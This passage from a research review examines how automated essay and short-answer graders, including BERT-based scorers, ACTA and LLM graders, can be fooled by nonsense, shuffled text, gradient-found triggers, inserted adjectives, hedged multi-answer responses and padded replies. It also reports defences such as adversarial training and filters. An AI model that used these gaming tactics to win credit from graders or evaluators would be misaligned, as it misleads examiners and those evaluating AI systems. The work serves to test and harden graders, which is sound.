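| Question and school background | 21% | 19% | 13% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of the feature groups that matched each scorer. The organisation scorer matched discourse relations most and the language scorer matched word lists most, as the researchers had expected. This is some evidence that the scorers had learned different things. It is also consistent with the bag-of-words account, because a model that only counted words like "however" and "because" would also match discourse relations.

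All four scorers also had components that correlated with simple statistics, most clearly the number of paragraphs. Fiacco and colleagues think that the components matching school background, which looked worrying, mostly reflect the topic, because some questions had been used at only a few schools.

Many of the matches are weak. A correlation of 0.2 counted as a match, and at that level one measurement accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. The smallest comparison used 72 essays, and in a sample of that size unrelated measurements pass the threshold about 9% of the time.

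*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) suggests that DeBERTa models scoring different traits depend on much the same properties of the text. Hemenway and Wolfe trained separate models to score expression and conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics) on three school writing questions, with about 12,700 responses each. They trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict DeBERTa's scores from 61 measurable features. On responses not used to train it, the forest reproduced 81 to 95% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores.

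For each question, the expression and conventions models shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features. The top feature in all six models was cohesion strength, which combines vocabulary overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. The expression models gave relatively more weight to vocabulary, and the conventions models gave more to clause length and sentence control.

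Hemenway and Wolfe also checked the leading features against the rubrics. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90 to 95% of the importance for expression, but only 12 to 18% for conventions. The conventions scorer may be rewarding generally good writing instead of correct grammar. The mismatch could also come from the features, since the grammar measures were crude, or from the matching, which one researcher did alone. Hemenway and Wolfe say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

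A forest that closely imitates DeBERTa on ordinary essays doesn't show how DeBERTa would score manipulated ones. In honest writing, longer, more cohesive essays also tend to have better grammar, so a forest can predict the scores well without using the same information as the model. Copying an essay, one such manipulation, doubles the number of sentences and leaves the overlap between most neighbouring sentences unchanged, so cohesion strength should increase. If cohesion strength raises scores, as seems likely, copying should raise them too, and it did with Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa scorer. Nobody has run the copying test on Hemenway and Wolfe's models.

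### Reading and steering an LLM's activations

None of these methods shows whether a model uses the information researchers find in it. Huang and colleagues addressed this question in October 2026 with probing and steering. They studied 25 open base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The essays were 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan.

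A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something from activations. Huang and colleagues recorded each model's activations just before it wrote a score, then fitted a regression to predict the human score from them. They trained each probe on all the responses to a task except one, predicted the human score for the remaining one, and repeated this for every response. At the best layer, the probes explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores for full essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. The probes clearly beat chance for all 25 models on the essays, but for only 9 on the short answers.

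Other teams have also found information about essay quality in language models' activations. *From Texts to Scores* (Zuo, You and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent evidence of it in eight models, using essays in English and Portuguese. *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues) uses probes to score essays on questions that were not in the probes' training data.

A successful probe shows only that the model contains the information. In Huang and colleagues' models, probes usually did worse towards the last layer, where they typically explained about a third less variation than at their best layer. In 14 of 75 cases, a probe on the last layer did worse than guessing the average score. Some of the information a probe can read may therefore never affect the model's score.

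Steering tests what drives the score by changing the model's activations and observing the result. Huang and colleagues took 26 high-scoring responses and used another language model, Llama 3.3, to damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters, working separately, correctly identified the damaged quality in all 104 altered versions. For each quality, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the damaged versions from the average for the originals. The difference, called a direction, is a pattern of changes to the activations that should make the model treat a response as having, say, better grammar.

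They then added a direction to the model's activations while it processed a damaged response. To detect small effects, they measured the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them. For example, a probability of 0.6 for a 3 and 0.4 for a 4 gave an expected score of 3.4.

Five of the six directions raised scores by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points, while the sixth, for the relevance of arguments, had no detectable effect. Matching the direction to the flaw in the response made little difference. On a response with damaged grammar, for example, the vocabulary direction raised the score almost as much as the grammar direction. Across all comparisons, the matching direction was better by 0.0074 points, or about 2% of the effect. Even for the quarter of directions that the team had measured most reliably, the advantage was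 only about 8%, with a rise of 0.67 points against 0.61.

In the two longer tasks, however, the directions for grammar, vocabulary and cohesion were partly distinct. When the researchers removed the component shared by all of a task's directions, what remained no longer raised scores. They conclude that the models have one shared control over the score instead of a separate control for each criterion. The direction for spelling and punctuation was the strongest, which suggests that surface features may affect these models' scores more than deeper qualities do.

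This conclusion is less secure because the models gave a single overall score, which should rise when any criterion improves. A careful human rater who came to think better of an essay's vocabulary would also raise its overall score, even if the real problem was grammar. The original essays were already strong, so their undamaged qualities had less room to improve, but steering can push activations beyond anything a real essay would produce. Asking the models for a separate grammar score while steering vocabulary would test independence more directly.

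The models were also poor graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their scores and human scores. The largest had about 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The seven models that agreed best with people showed the same lack of selectivity, but none was instruction-tuned, unlike the LLM graders in most scoring studies. Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses, so the estimates are noisy.

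Huang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the shared control. The models may merge qualities the test is meant to keep separate, or they may reproduce the halo effect, in which a human rater's overall impression of an essay affects the marks for each criterion. Comparing the models with human marks for each criterion could distinguish between these explanations, but the 75 responses have only overall human scores.

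## Simulated guessing and nonsense answers in short-answer grading

A student who doesn't know the answer to a short question may copy words from the question or list every answer that comes to mind. Many short answers are marked either right or wrong, so a student who fools the grader gets full marks, whereas manipulating an essay scorer usually gains only a point or so on a longer scale. Testers of automatic short-answer grading (ASAG) systems therefore generate wrong answers and measure the false positive rate, the share that the grader accepts as correct.

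### How nonsense can match a correct answer

Many short-answer graders compare a new answer with answers that people have already marked, find the most similar one and copy its mark. To measure similarity, they turn each answer into a list of numbers and usually calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists. When the numbers are simple counts, the cosine is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with nothing in common.

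Suppose a grader for the wildflower question, whose answer is "to attract insects", records which pairs of neighbouring letters occur in each answer. Letter pairs are useful because they allow misspelled words to match. For lists of this kind, the cosine is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{pairs in both answers}}{\sqrt{\text{pairs in answer 1} \times \text{pairs in answer 2}}}$$

The grader has only two marked answers, "attract insects" (right), which contains 11 different pairs, and "look pretty" (wrong), which contains 8.

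| New answer | Different pairs | Pairs shared with "attract insects" | Similarity to "attract insects" | Similarity to "look pretty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so insecs come" | 9 | 4 | 4/√(9 × 11) = 0.40 | 0 |
| "ctsnsra" | 6 | 4 | 4/√(6 × 11) = 0.49 | 0 |

The nonsense answer and the pupil's correct answer are both closest to the correct reference answer, so the grader accepts both. Requiring a minimum similarity would not help in this case, because any minimum high enough to reject the nonsense would also reject the pupil's answer.

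Newer graders turn each answer into a list of numbers using a language model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Such a model would probably place "so insecs come" much closer to the right answer than it would a random string. But even a meaningless answer has a nearest neighbour, and words copied from the question may be placed near the right answer because they concern the same subject.

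### From random letters to shuffled answers

Researchers were concerned about this kind of guessing before neural graders existed. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) urged testing companies to investigate it as states began to rely on automated scoring. They found that public ASAP-SAS systems were vulnerable to answers with repeated text or added academic words.

In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tested answers that contained no knowledge. They generated these answers with seven basic methods, ranging from random letters to fluent text.

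| Method | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Random letters | Draws letters and spaces with equal probability |
| Letter sequences | Joins sequences of one to five letters, favouring common ones |
| Random words | Draws words with equal probability from a general English vocabulary |
| Word sequences | Joins sequences of one to five words, favouring common ones |
| Nouns | Lists nouns from the question's materials and from student answers |
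| Shuffled answers | Puts the words of a correct answer in random order |
| Language-model text | Has GPT-2, an early language model, continue from the first 5% of a student's answer |

The letter and word sequences came from either general English or real student answers to the same question. Counting each source and sequence length separately, the team had 25 versions and generated 1,000 answers with each.

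Ding and colleagues tested two scorers trained on the ten ASAP-SAS questions. The first was a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, which used letter sequences, word sequences and answer length. The second was a neural network that processed the words in order and also used their spelling. The network agreed better with human raters on real answers, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.77 against 0.67, but it rejected only 53% of the fake answers, while the simpler classifier rejected about 77%. They counted any score above zero as acceptance, so some accepted answers earned only partial credit.

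Both scorers accepted more answers made from student vocabulary than answers made from general English. On average, the simpler classifier wrongly accepted shuffled answers more often than any other type, presumably because they keep all the words of a correct answer. Up to 60% of shuffled answers earned credit from a scorer.

Ding and colleagues assume that a shuffled answer deserves no credit. That is reasonable for most ASAP-SAS answers, since 40 words in random order make no sense, but less clearly so for very short ones. A teacher who ignores grammar might well accept "insects attract to" as an answer to the wildflower question. Answers made of random letters never deserve credit, but on one question each scorer accepted more than 90% of them.

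For the simpler classifier this was question 2, about an experiment on stretching plastics. The classifier gave full marks to the string in the paper's title. The letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" were the most common features in the nonsense that scored highest. These pairs also occur in words that good answers might contain, such as "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is a unit of mass. The classifier had learned that the pairs go with good marks but not that they need to belong to a word.

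The team tried removing letter sequences and single words from the simpler classifier, which then rejected nearly all of most kinds of fake answer, though it still accepted some (under 40%) of those built from word sequences. This change disadvantages honest students who misspell words, because letter sequences allow a content scorer to recognise "bambboo" as bamboo. Adding grammatical relations between words improved the rejection rate by less than two percentage points. Removing the network's letter-level input raised its rejection of letter sequences and random words by about 15%, but left it vulnerable to most other kinds of fake answer.

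Adversarial training gave the best trade-off. Ding and colleagues added 1,000 shuffled answers, each scored zero, to the simpler classifier's training data. The classifier then rejected most fake answers of every kind, including kinds it had not trained on, and lost less accuracy on real answers than it did when they removed features. They still considered it vulnerable.

They also tried filtering answers before scoring. One filter flagged an answer if more than 86% of its words were missing from a dictionary. It worked well on strings of letters, but it also flagged about 3.6% of real answers and can't detect nonsense made of real words. Another filter flagged any answer containing a word absent from the training answers. It caught more fakes but also flagged over half the real answers, since students regularly use words that don't appear in a small training set.

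### Adding words to wrong answers

Random letters are a useful worst case, but few students would submit them. More realistically, a student might write a genuine attempt and add something to help it pass. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing's *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (2020) describes a search for universal triggers that students could put in front of any answer. The search was gradient-based, like the one Singla and colleagues later applied to essay scorers.

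Their target was a fine-tuned BERT grader that compares a student's answer with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or contradictory. They trained ten copies on SciEntsBank, a collection of marked answers to school science questions, and attacked the two best. They searched for triggers using one copy (grader A below) and mostly a separate set of answers about electricity. The table shows the percentage of incorrect answers that each copy labelled correct, with and without the most effective trigger for that row.

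| Test answers | Grader A, no trigger | Grader A, trigger | Grader B, no trigger | Grader B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | 12.4% | 21.3% | 17.7% | 32.5% |
| New questions | 27.4% | 37.5% | 27.2% | 50.0% |
| New subjects | 22.0% | 37.1% | 29.0% | 46.1% |

The triggers worked, but more than half of the acceptances in every row would have happened without them. Both copies were already poor at rejecting wrong answers to questions they had not trained on.

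Filighera and colleagues point out that with a rate of 37.5%, a student could pass an exam with a 50% pass mark by answering only 20% of the questions correctly, because the other 80% of answers would earn 0.8 × 37.5%, or 30% of the marks. Without a trigger, the student would need to answer about 31% correctly (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.274 = 0.5). The trigger therefore lowers the share of correct answers needed by about 11 percentage points, and the grader's ordinary mistakes account for the rest of the drop from 50%. With grader B, a student could expect to reach 50% without answering any question correctly.

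Both calculations assume that the student's wrong answers resemble those in the test set. Filighera and colleagues note that many of the answers whose labels changed showed at least vague familiarity with the topic. A student who wrote gibberish after the trigger might do much worse. The rates are also somewhat favourable to the attacker, because the researchers tried at least 20 triggers on the test answers and reported the best.

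The best triggers were two words long. The best three-word trigger did worse, and with the best four-word trigger, grader A wrongly accepted 9 answers to familiar questions, down from 31. In Singla and colleagues' tests on essays, however, longer triggers raised more scores. Filighera and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from earlier trigger research because they define success more strictly, counting only changes to "correct".

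Some triggers found with grader A worked even better on grader B. The researchers conclude that keeping a grading model secret is no defence. Their evidence is limited, because the two graders had the same design and training data. Triggers that also fooled a different kind of model would be stronger evidence.

Students can find weaknesses without such a search. In a later experiment described in *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing gave the BERT grader to students on a university course about educational technology and asked them to find answers it misjudged. The students reported that it ignored negation, reacted to keywords and sometimes changed the grade after a small change in wording.

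In 2023, Filighera and other colleagues published a less conspicuous attack that inserts common adjectives before nouns and common adverbs before verbs in incorrect answers. It requires no access to the grader's internals, and it lowered the accuracy of two transformer graders, BERT and T5, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Human graders found the altered answers less natural but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating, so the attack is harder to recognise as cheating than random letters or a pasted trigger. A second human marker would still mark the answer wrong but might have no reason to report the student.

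### Differences between questions and languages

In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems* (2024), Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues repeated many of these tests in English, German, French and Spanish. They generated 468,000 answers to three ASAP-SAS questions and trained a separate support vector machine for each question and data set, using the same features as Ding and colleagues' simpler classifier.

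The table shows the percentage of fake answers that received any credit. "Question words" are single words drawn at random from the question. "Adjectives" are real zero-scoring answers with adjectives inserted.

| Training answers | Question words: Q1 | Q2 | Q10 | Adjectives: Q1 | Q2 | Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, school students | 1 | 24 | 76 | 6 | 55 | 66 |
| English, crowd workers | 0 | 4 | 54 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
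| German | 0 | 67 | 52 | 0 | 26 | 23 |
| French | 1 | 60 | 53 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Spanish | 39 | 75 | 72 | 0 | 25 | 33 |

The rates range from 0 to 76% for the same type of classifier, so a false positive rate measured on one question is a poor guide to the rate on another. Differences between languages are harder to interpret, because the two English rows differ as much as many pairs of languages do, although their questions are identical. School students wrote the training answers for one English row and crowd workers wrote them for the other, and there were roughly five to seven times as many answers from the students.

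Lists of nouns from the question almost never earned credit, even though random words from the same text often did. The noun lists had only six or seven words, far fewer than the other fake answers, and Laarmann-Quante and colleagues think this may have influenced the result. Length could also help explain why inserted adjectives fooled the classifiers more often than inserted adverbs, since the program added more adjectives. The paper doesn't report how often the same wrong answers were accepted without the added words, so the table can't show how much of the credit came from the insertion.

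One classifier, trained on a random sample of 300 school students' answers to match the size of the other data sets, failed almost completely. On questions 2 and 10, it gave credit to every answer made from general English words and to nearly all the German, French and Spanish nonsense, although its training data was only in English. Only 14% and 17% of its training answers to these questions had a score of zero, and the researchers suggest that it never learned to recognise a wrong answer.

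Their results for question 10 support this explanation.

| Training answers for question 10 | Share of training answers scored 0 | Fake answers of random general words rejected |
|---|---|---|
| English, sample of 300 | 17% | 0% |
| English, all school students | 18% | 18% |
| Spanish | 19% | 19% |
| French | 33% | 93% |
| English, crowd workers | 38% | 71% |
| German | 40% | 88% |

A classifier must score every answer, even one that contains nothing it recognises. If most of its training answers earned credit, it may pass such an answer by default. The share of zeros in the training data isn't the whole explanation, however. On question 2, only 13% of the full set of school students' answers had scored zero, yet the classifier trained on them rejected almost all the random general words.

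Agreement with human raters did not show which classifiers accepted nonsense answers. On question 10, the classifier trained on 300 answers and the one trained on crowd workers' answers both had a QWK of 0.56, but one accepted all the general-word nonsense and the other rejected most of it.

The results also qualify Ding and colleagues' finding that a classifier accepted random strings. On question 2, Laarmann-Quante and colleagues' classifier for the full English set rejected at least 94% of every kind of letter-based nonsense. They did not test letters drawn with equal probability, and their software and training data differed from Ding and colleagues'. Still, the problem seems to have come more from one trained model than from the method. Both teams used classifiers much simpler than current graders, and the QWK of Laarmann-Quante and colleagues' ranged from 0.15 to 0.73.

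### Guessing in a medical exam

The most detailed evidence about realistic guessing comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), an American organisation that produces medical exams. Its grader, ACTA, uses a version of BERT designed to compare sentences. It finds the human-marked answer most similar to the new one and copies that answer's label, "correct" or "incorrect", if the similarity exceeds a set threshold.

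A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis. In one example, a 26-year-old man has tingling fingers, weak legs and absent reflexes two weeks after a respiratory infection, and the correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome. A student who doesn't know the answer could copy "weakness" and "reflexes" from the description, summarise the case, or list several diseases in the hope of getting credit for the right one despite the wrong ones.

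Baldwin and colleagues (2025) tested six such strategies on a nearest-match system. Five built answers from the question text, using random words, consecutive words, medical terms, keywords chosen by an expert, or a summary by GPT-3.5. These succeeded 6 to 16% of the time. The sixth, listing several answers of which only one was correct, succeeded 57% of the time.

Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, followed this up using 71 questions and 36,735 real responses from an end-of-semester exam at medical schools in the United States and Canada. They trained ACTA on about 70% of the responses, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.98 on the rest. F1 is high only if the grader accepts most correct answers and few incorrect ones. They then simulated answers using three strategies and treated them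 all as wrong, in line with the exam's marking rules for lists.

| Strategy | Simulated answers | ACTA's false positive rate | After training on all three strategies | After training on the other two only | GPT-4 (100 answers each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 14,657 | 0.061 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.11 |
| Summary of the case | 573 | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.03 |
| Several answers, one correct | 584 | 0.435 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.01 |

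Before any extra training, ACTA's weaknesses followed from how it works. Random words rarely resemble a diagnosis a student would write, but a summary of the symptoms is closer in meaning to the disease that causes them. A list that includes the correct answer shares wording with the marked answers that earned credit, and adding a wrong disease may not make the list different enough from those answers.

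Vulnerability also varied by question. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues plotted the answers to two questions, with similar answers placed close together. The simulated answers overlapped heavily with the correct ones for one question, but the two groups were mostly separate for the other.

Every simulated list contained the correct answer, which a real student can't guarantee, so the rate of 0.435 overstates the reward for listing. Suppose a student has narrowed the diagnosis to two equally likely diseases. Writing one of them gives a 50% chance of the mark, while writing both gives 43.5%. With three candidates, a single guess succeeds 33% of the time, so listing all three would be the better choice if ACTA accepted longer lists equally often. At the 57% rate that Baldwin and colleagues found, listing would be better even with two. The strategy therefore mainly helps students who can narrow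 the diagnosis to a few diseases that include the right one but can't choose among them.

### Retraining the medical grader

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues then added simulated answers, marked as incorrect, to ACTA's training data. When they trained on 70% of the simulated answers from all three strategies and tested on the remaining 30%, the false positive rates fell to between 0.017 and 0.041. ACTA's accuracy on real answers stayed about the same. At a false positive rate of 0.041, listing would be better than a single guess only for a student choosing among at least 25 equally likely answers.

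This remedy suits a nearest-match grader well. Each simulated answer added to the training data becomes a possible neighbour labelled "incorrect", so a new list or summary can match it instead of a correct answer. But the test was fairly easy, because the researchers split the simulated answers at random between the training and test sets. Both sets could therefore contain words from the same patient description, or similar mixtures of diseases. An exam board could generate simulated answers for every new question, but the results don't show how well ACTA would do on a question without them.

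In a second experiment, the researchers trained ACTA on two strategies and tested it on the third to see whether the training helps against an unfamiliar strategy. The rate for the held-out strategy fell from 0.189 to 0.040 for summaries and from 0.435 to 0.067 for lists. Training on summaries and lists gave no protection against words copied from the question, however, where the rate was 0.067, slightly higher than the 0.061 before retraining.

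The paper concludes that training on "strong" examples, meaning strategies that often fool the grader, helps more than training on weak ones. Its table doesn't support that. ACTA improved most on lists, after training on the two weaker strategies, and did not improve on copied words, even though that training included the strongest strategy. The amount of training data may matter more. About 15,000 other simulated answers were available for training when lists were the unfamiliar strategy, compared with fewer than 1,200 when copied words were.

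The team also combined ACTA with four BERT models pretrained on medical and scientific text. The better of two methods, a regression that weights the models' outputs, lowered the rate for copied words to 0.040 even when that strategy was absent from training. The rate for lists stayed at 0.068 when lists were absent from training. With all three strategies in training, the regression lowered the rate for lists from 0.041 to 0.035, but that test set had only about 175 lists, so the gain is one answer.

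A program generated all of these answers, and Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues acknowledge that real students may guess differently. They also acknowledge that training a grader to reject suspicious answers could penalise honest students who express themselves unusually, such as non-native speakers.

### Language models as answer checkers

The NBME team also gave GPT-4 the question and asked it to score the student's response. They tried adding sample correct answers, but the version without them worked best overall. On 100 real responses, GPT-4's accuracy was 93%, and it accepted 6% of the wrong ones.

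GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses were the reverse of ACTA's. It accepted only one list in 100, while the original ACTA accepted more than 43%. But it accepted 11 of the 100 answers made of copied words, the type ACTA had handled best. With samples this small, the true rate for copied words could be from about 6% to 19%, so GPT-4 may be no worse than the original ACTA on them. The difference on lists is far too large to be due to chance.

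GPT-4's explanations for its errors suggest why copied words sometimes worked. When a response contained only general words, GPT-4 inferred the diagnosis from the question and then graded the response as if it had included that diagnosis. It made similar mistakes with summaries. In one case, it accepted a response that described signs of hemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells, in a man on malaria drugs, although the correct answer also had to name the inherited enzyme deficiency behind the condition. With real responses, it sometimes accepted a vague term such as "heart disease" in place of a specific disease and sometimes rejected correct answers with minor misspellings.

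This error of supplying the missing answer appeared again in January 2026, when *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* replaced student responses with constant text such as "I don't know" or the single word "solution" and had Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, grade them. The model rejected more than 90% of these and other constant inputs. In some of the failures, it credited the student with the correct justification from the reference answer. Giving an LLM grader the reference answer therefore doesn't entirely prevent this mistake, which a nearest-match grader can't make because it never solves the question.

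Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested more elaborate guesses. They studied the evaluation of AI systems, where a language model compares a response with a reference answer, as in short-answer grading. Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered science and general knowledge questions and were also two of the four graders. Each model wrote a normal response to each question and three manipulated ones: one padded with extra words, one that was vague and gave several possible answers when the model was unsure, and one that gave the correct answer first and a contradictory one later.

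The manipulated responses mostly scored lower than the normal ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vague responses changed the grade from wrong to right in 0 to 9% of cases, depending on the models. When the graders could give partial credit, 13 to 49% of the vague responses scored higher than the normal ones. Khatore and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no grading is more robust, but part of the gap comes from how they define success. A rise of 0.1 counts under partial credit, while yes-or-no grading requires a change from wrong to right.

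The lower averages also do not prove that the graders detected the guessing. The models wrote each manipulated response from scratch, so it could contain less correct information than the normal one. In the paper's example, about the light that lithium ions emit, the normal response gives the wavelengths as one-ninth as long as hydrogen's. The vague response describes them only as shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. Leaving out the number justified a lower score, whether or not the grader also penalized the vague wording.

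Under yes-or-no grading on GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the four graders, gave much higher scores than the other three and sometimes marked every response in a group as correct. Yet its attack success rate was unremarkable, at 0 to 8%. An attack counts as successful only if the grader rejected the normal response and accepted the manipulated one, so a grader that accepts nearly everything leaves few rejections for an attack to overturn. A test of guessing therefore needs to report both how many wrong answers the grader accepts outright and how many it accepts only after manipulation.

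## Controlled edits given to language models that grade from a rubric

Trained scorers can agree closely with human raters and still give an essay almost the same score when its sentences are out of order. An LLM grader works from the rubric, so it might respond to organisation because the rubric mentions it. Testing this requires edits that change only one property of an essay.

### Eight edits to learners' essays

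Wang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of this kind in 2024, using essays by English learners. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the errors in each essay, then rewrote the corrected version in more complex or simpler language. Programs made the other five edits. Three of these altered half the sentences, by misspelling 30% of their words, adding subject-verb agreement errors, or swapping the positions of 30% of their words. The other two shuffled the sentences, either within paragraphs or across the whole essay.

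The table shows the average change in score for 1,100 TOEFL essays on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained scorers are fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The LLM graders received the rubric but no scored examples.

| Edit (expected direction) | Three trained scorers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected (up) | +0.99 to +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.58 | +0.64 |
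| Misspellings (down) | −0.79 to −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.37 | −0.56 |
| Agreement errors (down) | −0.22 to −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Words swapped (down) | −1.13 to −1.26 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.17 | −0.41 |
| More complex language (up) | +0.24 to +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +0.57 | +1.19 |
| Simpler language (down) | −0.27 to −0.69 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs (down) | −0.01 to −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
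| Sentences shuffled across the essay (down) | −0.01 to −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.19 |

Errors and swapped words strongly affected the three trained scorers' results. Wang and colleagues point out that BERT's 1.26-point penalty for swapped words is hard to reconcile with Singla and colleagues' description of such scorers as bags of words. But shuffling sentences across the whole essay hardly changed the trained scorers' results, while all four LLM graders gave lower scores.

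The sizes of the score changes are not strictly comparable between the two groups, because the groups produced scores differently. The trained scorers sorted essays into low, medium and high, and Wang and colleagues converted the probabilities into a score by counting the levels as 1, 3 and 5. The LLM graders gave scores in half-point steps. But the groups still differ when the effect of shuffling on each model is compared with the effect of misspellings on the same model. Shuffling the whole essay lowered the LLM graders' scores by between a third and two-thirds as much as misspellings did, and the trained scorers' scores by at most 7% as much.

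The LLM graders' penalties were still small. In Kabra and colleagues' survey, people deducted an average of 24% for shuffled sentences, or about 0.7 points on an essay scored 3 if the percentage is of the original score. GPT-4 deducted 0.29 points, less than it deducted for subject-verb errors in half the sentences. These results don't show that the graders judged organisation separately from other qualities, and Huang and colleagues found no separate control for organisation in the smaller base models they steered.

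### Showy vocabulary and shorter essays

Llama 3 70B's scores changed most for the rewrites in more complex language, which raised them by 1.19 points, six times as much as shuffling the whole essay lowered them. The rubrics reward a wide vocabulary, but appropriate word choice is also a criterion, and no human rater scored the rewrites. In one of them, a student's plan to "open my own personal store" becomes an ambition to "inaugurate my own boutique", and some readers would prefer the original. Students can get this kind of rewrite from any chatbot, so this result matters more for cheating than the shuffling result does.

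To check what GPT-4 Turbo had changed, Wang and colleagues compared seven measurements of the essays before and after each rewrite, using Cohen's d. This is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}}{s}$$

A d of 1 means that the average moved by one standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. As intended, error correction greatly reduced the density of errors (d = −5.1) and barely changed the number of words (d = −0.1). The complex rewrites also kept their length, but the simpler rewrites were shorter (d = −1.06 for the number of words), although the instructions asked for the same length. BERT's 0.69-point penalty for simpler language may therefore be partly a penalty for shorter essays.

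The trained scorers agreed with human raters more closely than the LLM graders did, the opposite of their ranking in the shuffling results. On the TOEFL essays, the trained scorers had a QWK of about 0.74, while the LLM graders ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 100 scored essays raised its QWK from 0.41 to 0.59, and with 400 essays it came close to BERT. Wang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model still responded to the edits, so a grader can gain agreement with human raters without losing that sensitivity.

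They left out edits to content because changing what an essay says also changes its language. Their results cover sentence order but don't show whether a grader detects a false or irrelevant claim. All the models they tested are now several generations old.

### Whether the feedback changed too

An LLM grader can explain its score, and the explanation should change when the essay changes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write feedback on 200 pairs of original and edited essays. Three trained annotators compared the feedback for each pair, without seeing the essays, and voted on whether it revealed the edit.

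The feedback revealed all of the more complex rewrites, 80% of the essays with swapped words and 68% of those with misspellings. It revealed only 40% of the essays with sentences shuffled within paragraphs and 20% of those shuffled throughout. Each edit had about 25 pairs, so 20% is about five essays. Wang and colleagues suggest that the originals were already weakly organised, so GPT-4 commented on organisation in both versions. A student whose score dropped because sentences were out of order would often have received much the same advice as before.

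Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found a closer match between scores and feedback in six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. Essays scored higher when they drew more praise and lower when they drew more criticism. This test is easier to pass because the models wrote the score and the explanation in the same reply, so the two could agree regardless of what had determined the score.

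### A scorer that looks for signs of a skill

In March 2026, Walsh and Ivan published the most detailed set of controlled edits to date. Their hybrid scorer combines GPT-5-series models with a regression. They built it from 26,571 answers by 910 students at six schools. Trained raters had scored all the answers, and the hybrid scorer performed comparably to them. The table gives the main results for the 545 answers that Walsh and Ivan altered.

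| Version of the answers | Mean score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.11 | – |
| Answer appears twice | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Errors in 10% of characters | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| Errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
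| Errors in 35% of characters | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| Errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Reworded at grade level 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Reworded at grade level 13.2 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer on average but left the mean score unchanged, which is the best evidence that length alone does not raise scores here. Duplication lowered scores, which it did not do with Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa scorer.

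Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. Corrupting a tenth of the characters raised the mean score by 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval for d (0.01 to 0.18) just excludes zero, yet typos can't have improved the answers. Walsh and Ivan compared every altered set with the original scores but do not report scoring the unaltered answers a second time, which would have shown how much scores vary when the answers stay the same. The stock phrase's gain of 0.17 points is not much larger than the gain from corrupted characters.

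In the reading-level test, the simplest and most complex versions are ten grade levels apart, and their scores differ by 0.33 points, more than the drop from duplication. Walsh and Ivan call the differences very small or negligible, but only for versions up to about six levels apart. The simplest version is shorter, but length doesn't explain the whole difference, because the versions at grade levels 4.7 and 13.2 had almost the same number of words (47 and 49) and scored 3.00 and 3.22. Longer words and sentences seem to raise scores a little, even on a test that isn't supposed to reward them.

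The d values also depend on how the researchers chose the answers. Sampling evenly across the score range probably gives a larger standard deviation than an ordinary class would have, and dividing by it makes every d smaller. The same 0.29-point loss from duplication would give a larger d in a group of students with similar scores.

### How far the result extends to essays

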